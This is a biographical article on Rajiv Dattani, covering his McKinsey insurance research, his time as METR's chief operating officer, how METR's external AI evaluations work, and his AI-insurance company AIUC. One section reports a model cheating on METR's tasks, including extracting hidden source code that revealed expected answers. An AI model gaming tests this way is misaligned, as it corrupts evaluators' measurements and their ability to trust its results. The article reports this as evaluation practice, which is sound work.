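# Rajiv Dattani: from McKinsey and METR to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

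## Education and career at McKinsey

Rajiv Dattani now works on insurance for artificial intelligence. He was previously a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, where he advised insurers and investment firms. He then became chief operating officer of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. He later founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with Rune Kvist and Brandon Wang. The company writes a standard for AI agents, certifies agents against it and arranges insurance for them.

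Dattani's career spans two fields, each with its own terms. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with little human direction. For example, an agent handling a refund might look up the order, check the shop's policy and send the money. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it fails. *Red teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, for instance by urging the refund agent to pay someone who bought nothing.

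In insurance, *underwriting* means assessing a risk and deciding whether to insure it, at what price and on what terms. The price the customer pays is the *premium*. *Reinsurance* is insurance that insurers buy. For example, an insurer with ten thousand houses on one stretch of coast can pay a reinsurer to bear part of the loss if a hurricane hits them all.

### Oxford and London

Dattani studied philosophy, politics and economics at St Anne's College, Oxford, and holds an MA in the subject, according to his McKinsey profile, *Rajiv Dattani*. Oxford awards the MA to its arts graduates some years after the BA, without further study, so the title alone does not indicate a postgraduate degree. The Pedowitz Group, which interviewed him on its podcast in 2026, calls him an "Oxford-trained economist", a less complete description since economics was one of his three subjects.

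He was a partner in McKinsey's London office, where his clients were insurers, asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) and private-equity firms (which buy companies, usually to improve and resell them). McKinsey's profile of him lists his subjects as strategy, mergers and acquisitions, and "performance transformations", which are programmes that change how a company runs to improve its results. The profile describes four projects without naming the clients. He advised a global insurer on a strategic transformation, designed and carried out a performance transformation for an asset manager, and helped a global manager of alternative assets define a new strategy. He also developed how a large financial institution allocated capital among the parts of its business.

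METR's *Rajiv Dattani*, a short staff biography, describes the same career as strategy, risk and regulatory management across several industries, most recently financial services. Only strategy appears in both accounts. McKinsey was writing for insurers and investors who might hire him, while METR was writing for the AI labs, government institutes and funders it employed him to deal with, for whom experience of risk and regulation matters more than experience of mergers. Both descriptions can be true, but his published work fits McKinsey's better, since most of it concerns deals and growth and treats regulators and risk controls as things a buyer has to handle.

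The publications also give the only firm dates. Dattani was writing for McKinsey by February 2022 and was a partner in London in May 2023.

### Splitting up the life insurer

McKinsey lists five articles under his name, published between those two dates. Four concern life insurance and pensions, and the fifth concerns property and casualty insurance, which covers damage to things and liability to other people. Most of them discuss which jobs an insurer should keep and which it should hand to someone with better skills or cheaper capital. He wrote at least three with colleagues.

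The earliest, from February 2022, is McKinsey's *Why private equity sees life and annuities as an enticing form of permanent capital*, by Ramnath Balasubramanian, Alex D'Amico, Dattani and Diego Mattone. A life insurer collects premiums now and pays out years or decades later. In between, it invests the money, and if the investments earn more than the policies cost, it keeps the difference. A private-equity firm that controls a life insurer therefore gets a large pool of money to invest without having to return it to investors on a timetable. The four estimate that doing this well returns 10 to 14 percent a year. They cite an analysis in which US insurers backed by private equity earned 0.62 percentage points more on their investments than the industry average. Insurers typically hold about ten times as much in assets as in shareholders' equity, so that gap adds roughly six percentage points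 to return on equity, before tax and any extra losses.

Those extra losses are the weak point, because the higher yield comes largely from moving money into riskier assets that are harder to sell. The four consultants warn that a decade of favorable credit conditions had hidden the danger. Retirement Income Journal was blunter about so many investors rushing to the same side of the boat: "I think the boat might tip." Investors continued to enter the market. In 2022 Dattani and his colleagues counted over $900 billion of life and annuity assets under private ownership in Western Europe and North America. McKinsey's *Beyond $1 trillion* puts the assets of insurers with private-capital backing at nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025. This growth doesn't show that the investments are safe, because a portfolio of risky loans looks healthy until borrowers start to default.

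Four months later Dattani, Balasubramanian, Asheet Mehta and Andrew Reich extended the argument to the whole company in McKinsey's *Unbundling value*. They note that most listed life and annuity insurers missed the boom in US share prices that followed the 2008 financial crisis. (An annuity turns savings into regular payments.) They advise life insurers to treat their company as four linked parts rather than one business, and to ask whether they do each part better than a specialist would.

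Product development and risk assessment come first. Platforms backed by private capital had taken 20 percent of new business in fixed annuities and 40 percent in fixed-indexed annuities, whose returns depend partly on a market index. Listed companies led the individual life insurance market in 2010 with a 42 percent share, but by 2022 mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, held 56 percent.

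The second link is investment. Among insurers with more than $50 billion in assets, the gap in yield between the top and bottom quarters was 135 basis points, or $675 million a year on a $50 billion portfolio. The four acknowledge that skill doesn't explain the whole gap, since different policies call for different investments. They still see a strong case for insurers that invest poorly to hire outside managers, and a third of life insurers had already placed more than half their assets with unaffiliated firms.

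In distribution, the third link, insurers had traditionally used their own sales forces. Affiliated agents sold nearly half of individual life policies in the United States in 2000 and a third in 2020. Independent agents, banks and broker-dealers gained almost all of the share they lost. Companies that only distribute insurance had returned 2.6 times as much to shareholders as life insurers had, and investors paid nearly 2.9 times as much for each dollar of the distributors' earnings.

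Life insurers did worst against other industries in operations and technology, the last link. Their costs had risen relative to the size of their business over 20 years, and the best North American performers ran at half the expense ratio of the bottom quarter. Old policies make these costs hard to cut, because an insurer that modernises the computers behind a product it no longer sells has to spread the expense over fewer policies each year.

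From this the four consultants predict that most insurers will find themselves distinctive in only one or two links, and that three kinds of company will emerge:

- *Product origination specialists* design and underwrite policies but keep only those that tie up little capital, passing the others to partners.
- *Balance sheet specialists* take on the risks that others originate and invest the money behind them.
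- *Integrated insurers* do nearly everything well, and there will be few of them.

They cite the growth of flow reinsurance, in which an insurer passes on new policies as it writes them, as evidence that the separation had begun. Flow reinsurance volume in US life insurance rose from $407 billion in 2015 to $598 billion in 2020.

The figures are good evidence that the gap between strong and weak insurers is wide and that specialists have taken over some of the work. They are weaker evidence that an insurer would do better by splitting up. Investors value distributors highly because distributors need little capital, and an insurer cannot get that valuation just by reporting its sales arm separately. The article also reports that many life insurers had already handed their old computer systems to outside providers and that most got delays, cost overruns and poor service, which is awkward for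 its thesis.

Hilton (2022), in *McKinsey: Life insurance business may segment in search of greater yields*, reported that Reich and Balasubramanian presented the idea at an industry conference in Chicago in October 2022. A month later, Agrawal, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) added a fourth kind of company, the distribution specialist, in *Global Insurance Report 2023*, and thanked Dattani for his contribution. AIUC would later use a similar division of labour, in which it assesses the risk of AI systems and insurers back the policies with their own balance sheets.

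Two further McKinsey articles cover narrower markets. *Grow or exit?*, from October 2022, concerns closed books, the old policies that an insurer still services but no longer sells. It puts the minimum for a competitive life insurer in continental Europe at roughly €2 billion in annual premiums. A company with €500 million would have to grow by 15 percent a year for ten years to get there, so the article recommends buying other insurers' books or selling one's own. *Capturing growth in the evolving UK savings and retirement market*, from March 2023, identifies four promising parts of the British pensions business, including bulk purchase annuities, through which a company pays an insurer to take over its pension obligations. The article forecasts up to £300 billion of these deals in four years, compared with about £125 billion in the previous four.

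### How outside money carries insured risk

The last article on the list, *Alternative capital in property and casualty* (Agarwal, Chia and colleagues, 2023), describes how investors from outside the insurance industry come to back insurance policies. Dattani wrote it with Mahima Agarwal and Chien-Teng Chia, both also of the London office, and Shannon Varney, a partner in Boston.

Traditionally, an insurer that wanted to shed risk went to a reinsurer, which covered the risk with its own capital. Alternative capital comes from investors such as hedge funds, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. The clearest example is a catastrophe bond. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for the deal, sells bonds to investors and holds their money. The insurer pays the vehicle for cover, and those payments go towards the investors' interest. The investors get their money back when the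 bond matures, unless a catastrophe of the agreed kind happens first, in which case the vehicle pays some or all of the money to the insurer.

Agarwal and colleagues list six other instruments. Collateralised reinsurance is a private contract that lets an investor without a credit rating act as a reinsurer. A sidecar pools outside investors' money with a reinsurer's own. In a fronting arrangement, outside investors work through an insurer with a credit rating. Industry loss warranties pay according to the whole industry's losses from an event. Catastrophe futures trade publicly and gain value as losses rise. Derivatives let investors trade catastrophe bonds and loss warranties.

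Investors like these deals because hurricanes do not depend on the stock market. The four authors report that insurance-linked securities, as such investments are called, returned 4 percent a year from 2005 to 2022, against 3 percent for global shares. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because their source note dates the share returns from 2008, and starting with the financial crisis makes shares look bad. The low correlation between the two is a stronger reason to invest than a one-point difference in returns.

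Insurers get another source of cover, which McKinsey's *Insuring the insurers* argues is cheaper. In arrangements such as collateralised reinsurance, they also get certainty of payment because the money sits in escrow for the length of the deal, which reinsurers do not ordinarily offer. The evidence on price uses the *rate-on-line*, the premium for a reinsurance contract divided by the most it can pay out. An insurer that pays $10 million for $100 million of cover has a rate-on-line of 10 percent. The rate for catastrophe cover rose by 106 percent after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, 60 percent after the attacks of September 11 and 76 percent after Hurricane Katrina. With far more outside money in the market, it rose by only 11 percent after the Atlantic hurricanes of 2017 and 2018 and 29 percent around the pandemic and Hurricane Ian. *Insuring the insurers* attributes this point to Dattani and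 Varney by name, making it one of the few claims from these years credited directly to him. It is plausible, since more sellers should mean smaller price rises, but five episodes of different sizes are not enough to separate the effect of new capital from everything else that changed in thirty years.

The forecast is more doubtful. In 2013 McKinsey's *Could third-party capital transform the reinsurance markets?* set out three scenarios for alternative capital: it might peak at its share of the market at the time, 15 to 20 percent, grow to between 25 and 35 percent, which the firm called disruption, or reach 40 percent or more. A decade later Agarwal and colleagues found that it had supplied 13 to 18 percent of reinsurance capital since 2015, in line with the lowest scenario, and stood at about $95 billion in a market of $560 billion. They still expected disruption, because demand for cover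 was growing faster than supply. Alternative capital did keep growing, to $115 billion in 2024 according to a figure from the broker Aon in Global Finance's *Global Insurance*. Whether its share also rose depends on how fast reinsurers added their own capital.

For the share to grow much, outside investors would have to accept risks other than natural catastrophes. This part of the article is the closest to Dattani's later work. Cyber insurance was the leading candidate. The article compared an estimated $945 billion of cyber losses in 2020 with a premium market of just over $9 billion at the end of 2021. The ratio exaggerates what insurers could sell, since much of that loss is uninsurable, but the market was plainly small. General liability appealed to investors much less, because claims can be very large and tend to move with the stock market. Motor liability was more attractive than other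 kinds of liability because claims arrive sooner and ample past data lets insurers estimate how bad they will be.

Agarwal and colleagues advise insurers to attract more investors by being open about the underlying risk and modeling the largest loss they could plausibly face. They also recommend parametric triggers, which pay when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level, without waiting for a damage assessment. The article mentions artificial intelligence once, as software that might match insurers' risks to investors' appetites.

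## Chief operating officer of METR

After McKinsey, Dattani joined METR, which is based in Berkeley, California. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a long interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from November 2025, he does not explain how he came to AI safety. The Pedowitz Group's write-up of its own interview with him covers only why he left METR.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes led at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Barnes had worked on forecasting AI progress with DeepMind's chief scientist and on safety at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023 and, according to METR's *Emma Abele*, helped turn the project into an independent nonprofit. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*.

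In its early tests, the group checked whether a model could improve itself, or copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. It also promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain capabilities. METR's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2024, noted that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all credited or endorsed this work. The group published its case for the policies in September 2023, before the earliest evidence that Dattani worked at METR.

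### The job and its dates

METR's 2024 tax filing is the best evidence for when he held the post. The extract on ProPublica's page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists him as chief operating officer and treasurer. The filing gives no start date, but two details point to the first half of 2024.

Dattani's pay was $230,384. METR was then offering $209,000 to $276,000 a year for a head of operations who would report to the chief operating officer. Dattani is unlikely to have earned less than his deputy, so he probably worked there for more than half the year. The filing gives Abele's title as "CEO/COO", so she may have done the chief operating officer's job until April 2024, when she moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research.

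METR's website still listed Dattani as chief operating officer in March 2025. By 23 July, when Fortune (2025) reported AIUC's first funding round, he was a co-founder of AIUC. Abele had gone on leave that February, and Barnes is now METR's chief executive.

According to METR's staff biography, Dattani led partnerships with AI labs, funders and other evaluators, including the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and oversaw operations. METR had about 20 people, and its advertisement for a new head of operations listed payroll, accounting, legal compliance, hiring, and contractors for work such as cybersecurity. The new hire would also prepare meetings with funders, labs and governments, and might help set up a team to run evaluations or audits. METR wanted someone with at least three years in management consulting or an equivalent job.

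Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, though many people in AI safety believed it had continuing access to unreleased models. METR confirmed in 2024 that it had no formal arrangement with any developer but was talking to several. By October it had evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview, but it has not credited Dattani with arranging that.

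METR also advised governments during these years. In September 2024 it commented on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse, and in March 2025 it sent the White House suggestions for its AI action plan.

### Funding

METR received its first large institutional grant while Dattani was responsible for relations with funders. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors that works through the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million would support METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR planned to test whether advanced models could act as autonomous agents, and RAND would focus on misuse. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) gives cyberattacks as an example of the danger.

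Dattani may well have worked on the bid, since dealing with funders was part of his job, but METR credited no individual with winning it in its announcement. METR's total revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million, nearly all of it from donations, so at least part of the $17 million must fall outside that year's accounts. Its expenses that year were $8.2 million. METR has since grown much larger, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

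METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Refusing this money makes it more independent than an auditor paid by its clients, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to test anything they have not released.

### Measuring AI in human hours

METR's best-known measure, the *50 percent time horizon*, dates from Dattani's time there. It is the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, regardless of how quickly the agent works.

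METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

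P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, the curve predicts success on 88 percent of 15-minute tasks, 73 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 27 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 23 minutes.

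The agent in the example fails half its one-hour tasks and still completes about one in eight that take four hours, so the Pedowitz Group's page is wrong to describe the score as the human time for the most complex task the AI could accomplish. Real results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

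A long horizon is also weaker evidence about jobs than it sounds. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human testers start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. An employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Pedowitz Group's page attributes METR's measurements to "Dattani's team", but his METR biography lists no research role.

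Progress has since sped up. METR (2026) revised its tests in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons* used the new estimates to calculate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year, but wrongly attributes that pace to the original chart.

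By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tests to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America. The paper also tested models on work that needs more judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

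### How an outside evaluation works

METR's most detailed accounts of testing unreleased models date from 2026, after Dattani had left the post. An evaluation begins with an agreement on access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to questions about risk, according to METR's (2026) summary of the evaluation. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic provided ten business days of access (METR, 2026). Only the METR researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's (2026) account of its confidentiality rules.

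The researchers then choose tasks. For Opus 5.5 they used five, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They use a much larger set when they measure a time horizon. They connect the model to software that gives it tools, adjust the setup on a few practice tasks, and run the model six times on each real task. These roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing.

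Next they look for cheating. Automated searches and human reviewers flag suspicious runs, and several people check them before deciding the score. This step can decide the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon depended on how the researchers treated such runs:

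| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

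The last step is the report, which the developer sees before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

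### Who decides on release

The Pedowitz Group promises on its page to cover what it was like "to sit in the chair deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release." The phrase is the group's own, and the page has no quotation from Dattani to support it. It also misdescribes METR, because a model's developer decides whether to release it.

In 2024, when Dattani was probably already working at METR, it published *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*. METR wrote that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its early tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. It had not tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the versions it received (train them further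 to see what they might become capable of).

The confusion is understandable, since METR described its work less carefully when recruiting. In a 2024 job advertisement, it claimed that its work "helps ensure the safe development and deployment of transformative AI systems." In January 2025, though, METR argued that testing before release was inadequate for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it.

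METR's findings can still inform a developer's decision. METR (2026) summarized a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could weigh that judgment, but did not need METR's permission to release the model. Dattani was further from such decisions than METR's evaluators, because he managed relations with the developers while the technical staff ran the tests.

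## Founding AIUC and the case for insurance

AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with a $15 million seed round, a startup's first large investment from outsiders. NFDG, the investment firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, led the round. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, supplied $10 million, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), reprinted from Inc. magazine. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that Friedman had wanted to back an AI insurer for a couple of years, because customers of GitHub's coding assistant worried about intellectual property. The other investors included Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann and Nathan Labenz, who later interviewed the founders on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Preqin's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, values the company at $57.4 million after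 the round, so the new investors got about a quarter of it. AIUC had five staff.

Rune Kvist, the chief executive, joined Anthropic in early 2022 as its first product and commercial hire, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He took the same Oxford degree as Dattani, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, previously founded a consumer underwriting business. AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) describes Dattani's background as insurance work at McKinsey and time at METR.

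The company was founded before its 2025 launch. Preqin dates it to 2024 and gives its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC (a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose). Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by one of the investors, also gives 2024. The Inc. report says the team started in December 2024, and the newsletter, written in 2025, says "late last year". Accounts that give 2025 have probably mistaken the launch for the founding. The name may have added to the confusion, because Caliber Labs gives launch day as the date it first used the name AIUC, according to TrademarkDir's *AIUC Trademark*.

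Dattani may have held both jobs for a few months, since METR still listed him in March 2025. Preqin and the newsletter name only Kvist and Dattani as founders, so Wang may have joined later.

### The argument for insurance

The Pedowitz Group's *Can you actually put a price on the risk of a machine* paraphrases Dattani's reasons for the move. He thinks markets usually notice and price a new risk before regulators do, and that insurers have the motive and the money to lead that work. He also fears that one serious AI accident could set the technology back a generation, as he believes the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power. Unlike METR, insurers can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

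The three founders published their case in July 2025 in the essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They wrote, "If the West slows down unilaterally, China could dominate the 21st century", but argued that reckless acceleration would cause accidents that halt progress. They considered AI regulation too slow and fragmented to manage both risks, and expected insurers to develop safety measures and revise them quickly.

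Dattani and Kvist developed the argument with Cristian Trout, a policy researcher then consulting for AIUC, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer. They argue that safety and progress depend on each other. Businesses won't buy technology they can't trust, and some of the techniques that made ChatGPT easier to control also made it more useful.

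Their best recent example is copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers if copyright holders sued them over the output of its AI tools. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Smaller companies couldn't credibly do the same, so some bought insurance, and insurers required them to adopt safeguards first. This is good evidence that customers value a financial guarantee, but weaker evidence that insurance makes AI safer, because the large companies were promising their own money and the op-ed gives no figures on whether the insured products improved.

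The founders also think somebody already carries the risk, usually without pricing it. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that most business policies don't mention AI, so a company can't be sure its cyber policy covers a break-in that AI made possible. Dattani compared this to the 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether older policies covered computer failures. Insurers eventually sold cyber cover separately, and the founders expect the same to happen with AI.

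### The incentive flywheel

The founders call their mechanism the *incentive flywheel*. It combines a standard that lists the safeguards a developer should have, an audit that checks for them, and insurance that pays when something goes wrong.

Suppose a startup wants to sell an AI customer-service agent to a bank. The bank wants evidence that the agent won't leak account details, and wants someone to pay if it does. The startup has an auditor test the agent against the standard, and buys an insurance policy. Because a safer agent gets a lower premium, the startup has a reason to fix the faults the auditor finds. The insurer pays for losses caused by any faults that remain, so it has a reason to support better standards and stricter audits.

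This works only if each party has a reason to be honest. Dattani wants audits because he doesn't expect honesty from developers, who can easily claim to follow a standard. Kvist argued in VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* that insurers do have such a reason. An insurer that exaggerates a risk loses customers to a cheaper rival, and one that understates it has to pay the claims and goes out of business.

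The second half of that argument works slowly when losses are rare. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges too little to cover it has a 60 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years. In the meantime, it takes customers from more careful insurers.

AIUC's own incentives are less clear, because it is involved in the standards, the audits and the insurance. It acts as a *managing general agent*, a firm that prices and writes policies on insurers' behalf. Dattani said that in the past insurers had funded the standards and the auditors. At AIUC, developers pay to have their own products certified.

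He answers that insurers will tie AIUC's pay to the profit on the policies, so AIUC will earn little or nothing if losses are large. Why You Should Join describes a weaker link, in which most of the insurance income would come from commissions on premiums, with a possible bonus if losses stay low. On those terms AIUC would earn money even from a bad policy, at least for a while. Kvist replies that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, and that it would go out of business.

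Kvist told Inc. that investors look to the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's, not to Goldman Sachs, to judge Goldman's bonds. But bond issuers pay the agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist cites Moody's, another agency, as an example of how private governance can fail. He told Labenz that the difference from rating agencies is a financial stake in the outcome. The exact terms of AIUC's commission are therefore important.

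### Fires, light bulbs and airbags

AIUC claims in its launch announcement that insurance repeatedly made progress possible "before regulators could catch up." The founders' three main examples are real, but the law mattered more in two of them than the founders suggest.

The first is the Philadelphia Contributionship, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752. Trout and colleagues call it America's first fire insurance mutual, though one had opened in Charleston in the 1730s and failed after a fire in 1740. The Contributionship did inspect houses and set prices according to their construction, but it only began refusing houses with trees in front in 1781. Owners who wanted to keep their trees then started a rival company, which covered them at a higher price. That supports Kvist's view that competition corrects an insurer that is too strict. It also shows that customers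 who dislike a safety rule can look for an insurer without it.

According to the Pedowitz Group, Dattani said the company checked building materials and trees long before such checks became part of formal building codes. But building codes were already old by then. London required houses to be brick or stone by law in 1667, after the Great Fire and more than a decade before the city's first fire insurance office opened.

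Underwriters Laboratories is a better precedent. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, and it tested electrical products and wrote safety standards, much as AIUC's founders describe. But unlike AIUC, it didn't earn commissions on insurance policies. Its tests also carried more weight because local electrical codes required approved equipment.

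The car example is the weakest. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and Trout and colleagues credit its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Most of that fall came before the institute could have had any effect. American roads had about 24 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921, 5 in 1960 and 1.5 in 2000. The institute began publishing its crash-test ratings in 1995, after the federal government started its own in the late 1970s.

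Insurers helped bring airbags into ordinary cars, largely by demanding regulation. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

The Pedowitz Group also reports Dattani saying that the insurer Progressive gave a 20 percent discount in the 1950s to drivers with seat belts and airbags. The date can't be right for airbags, because inventors patented early designs in that decade but carmakers didn't sell cars with them until the 1970s. Progressive may have offered the discount for seat belts alone, or offered it much later. The mistake may also be the interviewer's, since the same page calls METR "Meter" and AIUC-1 "AUC-1".

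### Between voluntary promises and regulation

Dattani described insurance to Labenz as a middle course between letting AI developers proceed under voluntary commitments and imposing strict regulation immediately. He thinks insurers have reasons to avoid both extremes. They collect more premiums when the AI industry grows, so they don't want rules that stop companies from deploying AI or that have nothing to do with real risks. They also pay for accidents, so they don't want developers to break their commitments.

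In comments to Goldman and Inc., Kvist argued against the alternatives to insurance. He said that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments, and that the European Union had begun drafting its AI Act in 2021, before much of the technology it now has to govern existed. AIUC plans to update its standard every quarter.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Inc., "There's no substitute to government regulation." She thought insurers should pay more attention to AI's risks, but worried that adopting AI so quickly conflicts with reducing its harms. This is a serious objection to AIUC, whose product is meant to speed up adoption. AIUC's founders still see a role for government. Kvist wants governments to handle larger dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and Dattani accepts that a market standard can't permanently replace federal and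 international rules.

The middle course also depends on the law more than the phrase suggests. Developers have little reason to insure against harm that nobody can make them pay for, and the most reckless can choose not to buy insurance. Drivers carry insurance largely because the law requires it. Dattani partly accepts this. He thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but insurance matters most for high-risk systems and those that could harm outsiders.

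This explains his objection to SB 813, a California bill that would have let private bodies certify AI developers that chose to follow their standards, and given those developers some protection from lawsuits. Dattani supports policies that create a market for outside oversight, but he said the bill failed to make companies own the risks they create. He opposes safe harbours that give developers "too many free passes".

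His position follows from the flywheel. If certification shields a developer from paying for an accident, the developer has less reason to insure against it, and no insurer loses money if the certifier does its job badly. AIUC could gain or lose commercially from a safe harbour. It would reduce demand for insurance, but Labenz suggested that AIUC might itself become a certifying body, and developers would have had a strong reason to buy its certificates.

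### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works best when there are many separate losses of moderate size. Labenz suggested that AI might be different, with a few enormous incidents causing most of the damage. Kvist replied that nobody yet knows how large the worst losses could be, and pointed to American nuclear power, where operators have to carry insurance and take responsibility for accidents even when a supplier is at fault. Kvist said the government pays for losses above about $15 billion. He told the Cosmos Institute that the Price-Anderson Act, which set up this scheme, is "the blueprint" for insuring risky but valuable technology.

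The scheme relies less on ordinary insurance than this implies. A nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide how to compensate the victims. More than 90 reactors share the cost, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. The timing also complicates the founders' argument. Congress passed the act in 1957, so the industry they use as a warning already had the insurance they recommend when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

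A cap also weakens the insurer's interest in preventing the worst accidents. Imagine a policy that pays at most $50 million, and two possible safeguards:

| What the safeguard prevents | Expected saving for the insurer | Expected saving for society |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss | $5,000 | $100 million |

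The second safeguard is worth 200 times as much to society as the first, but the insurer would pay 100 times as much for the first. Kvist responds that governments still benefit, because insurance pays for independent auditors who price risks and enforce good practice. That helps with catastrophes only if the safeguards that prevent ordinary losses also prevent extreme ones. A filter that stops a chatbot from inventing refunds probably does little to stop someone from using a model to design a virus.

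According to the Pedowitz Group, Dattani worries most that small errors will go unnoticed and build up as banks and payment systems come to depend on AI. This risk is also hard to insure, because one fault in a model used by thousands of companies could produce thousands of claims at once. He accepts that some systems will be uninsurable, and wants their developers to disclose the risk so that buyers can decide whether to take it.

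Kvist expects insurers to gain confidence gradually, first covering losses of millions or tens of millions of dollars, then hundreds of millions or low billions, and eventually tens of billions. In 2025 AIUC offered policies of up to $50 million.

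## Current work at AIUC and role at METR

Dattani's title at AIUC is co-founder. A photo caption in Goldman's launch article gives Kvist and Wang a second title each, but not Dattani. *The Trust Gap in AI*, a Security & GRC Decoded podcast interview with Dattani and his colleague David Meyer from about May 2026, also lists him only as co-founder.

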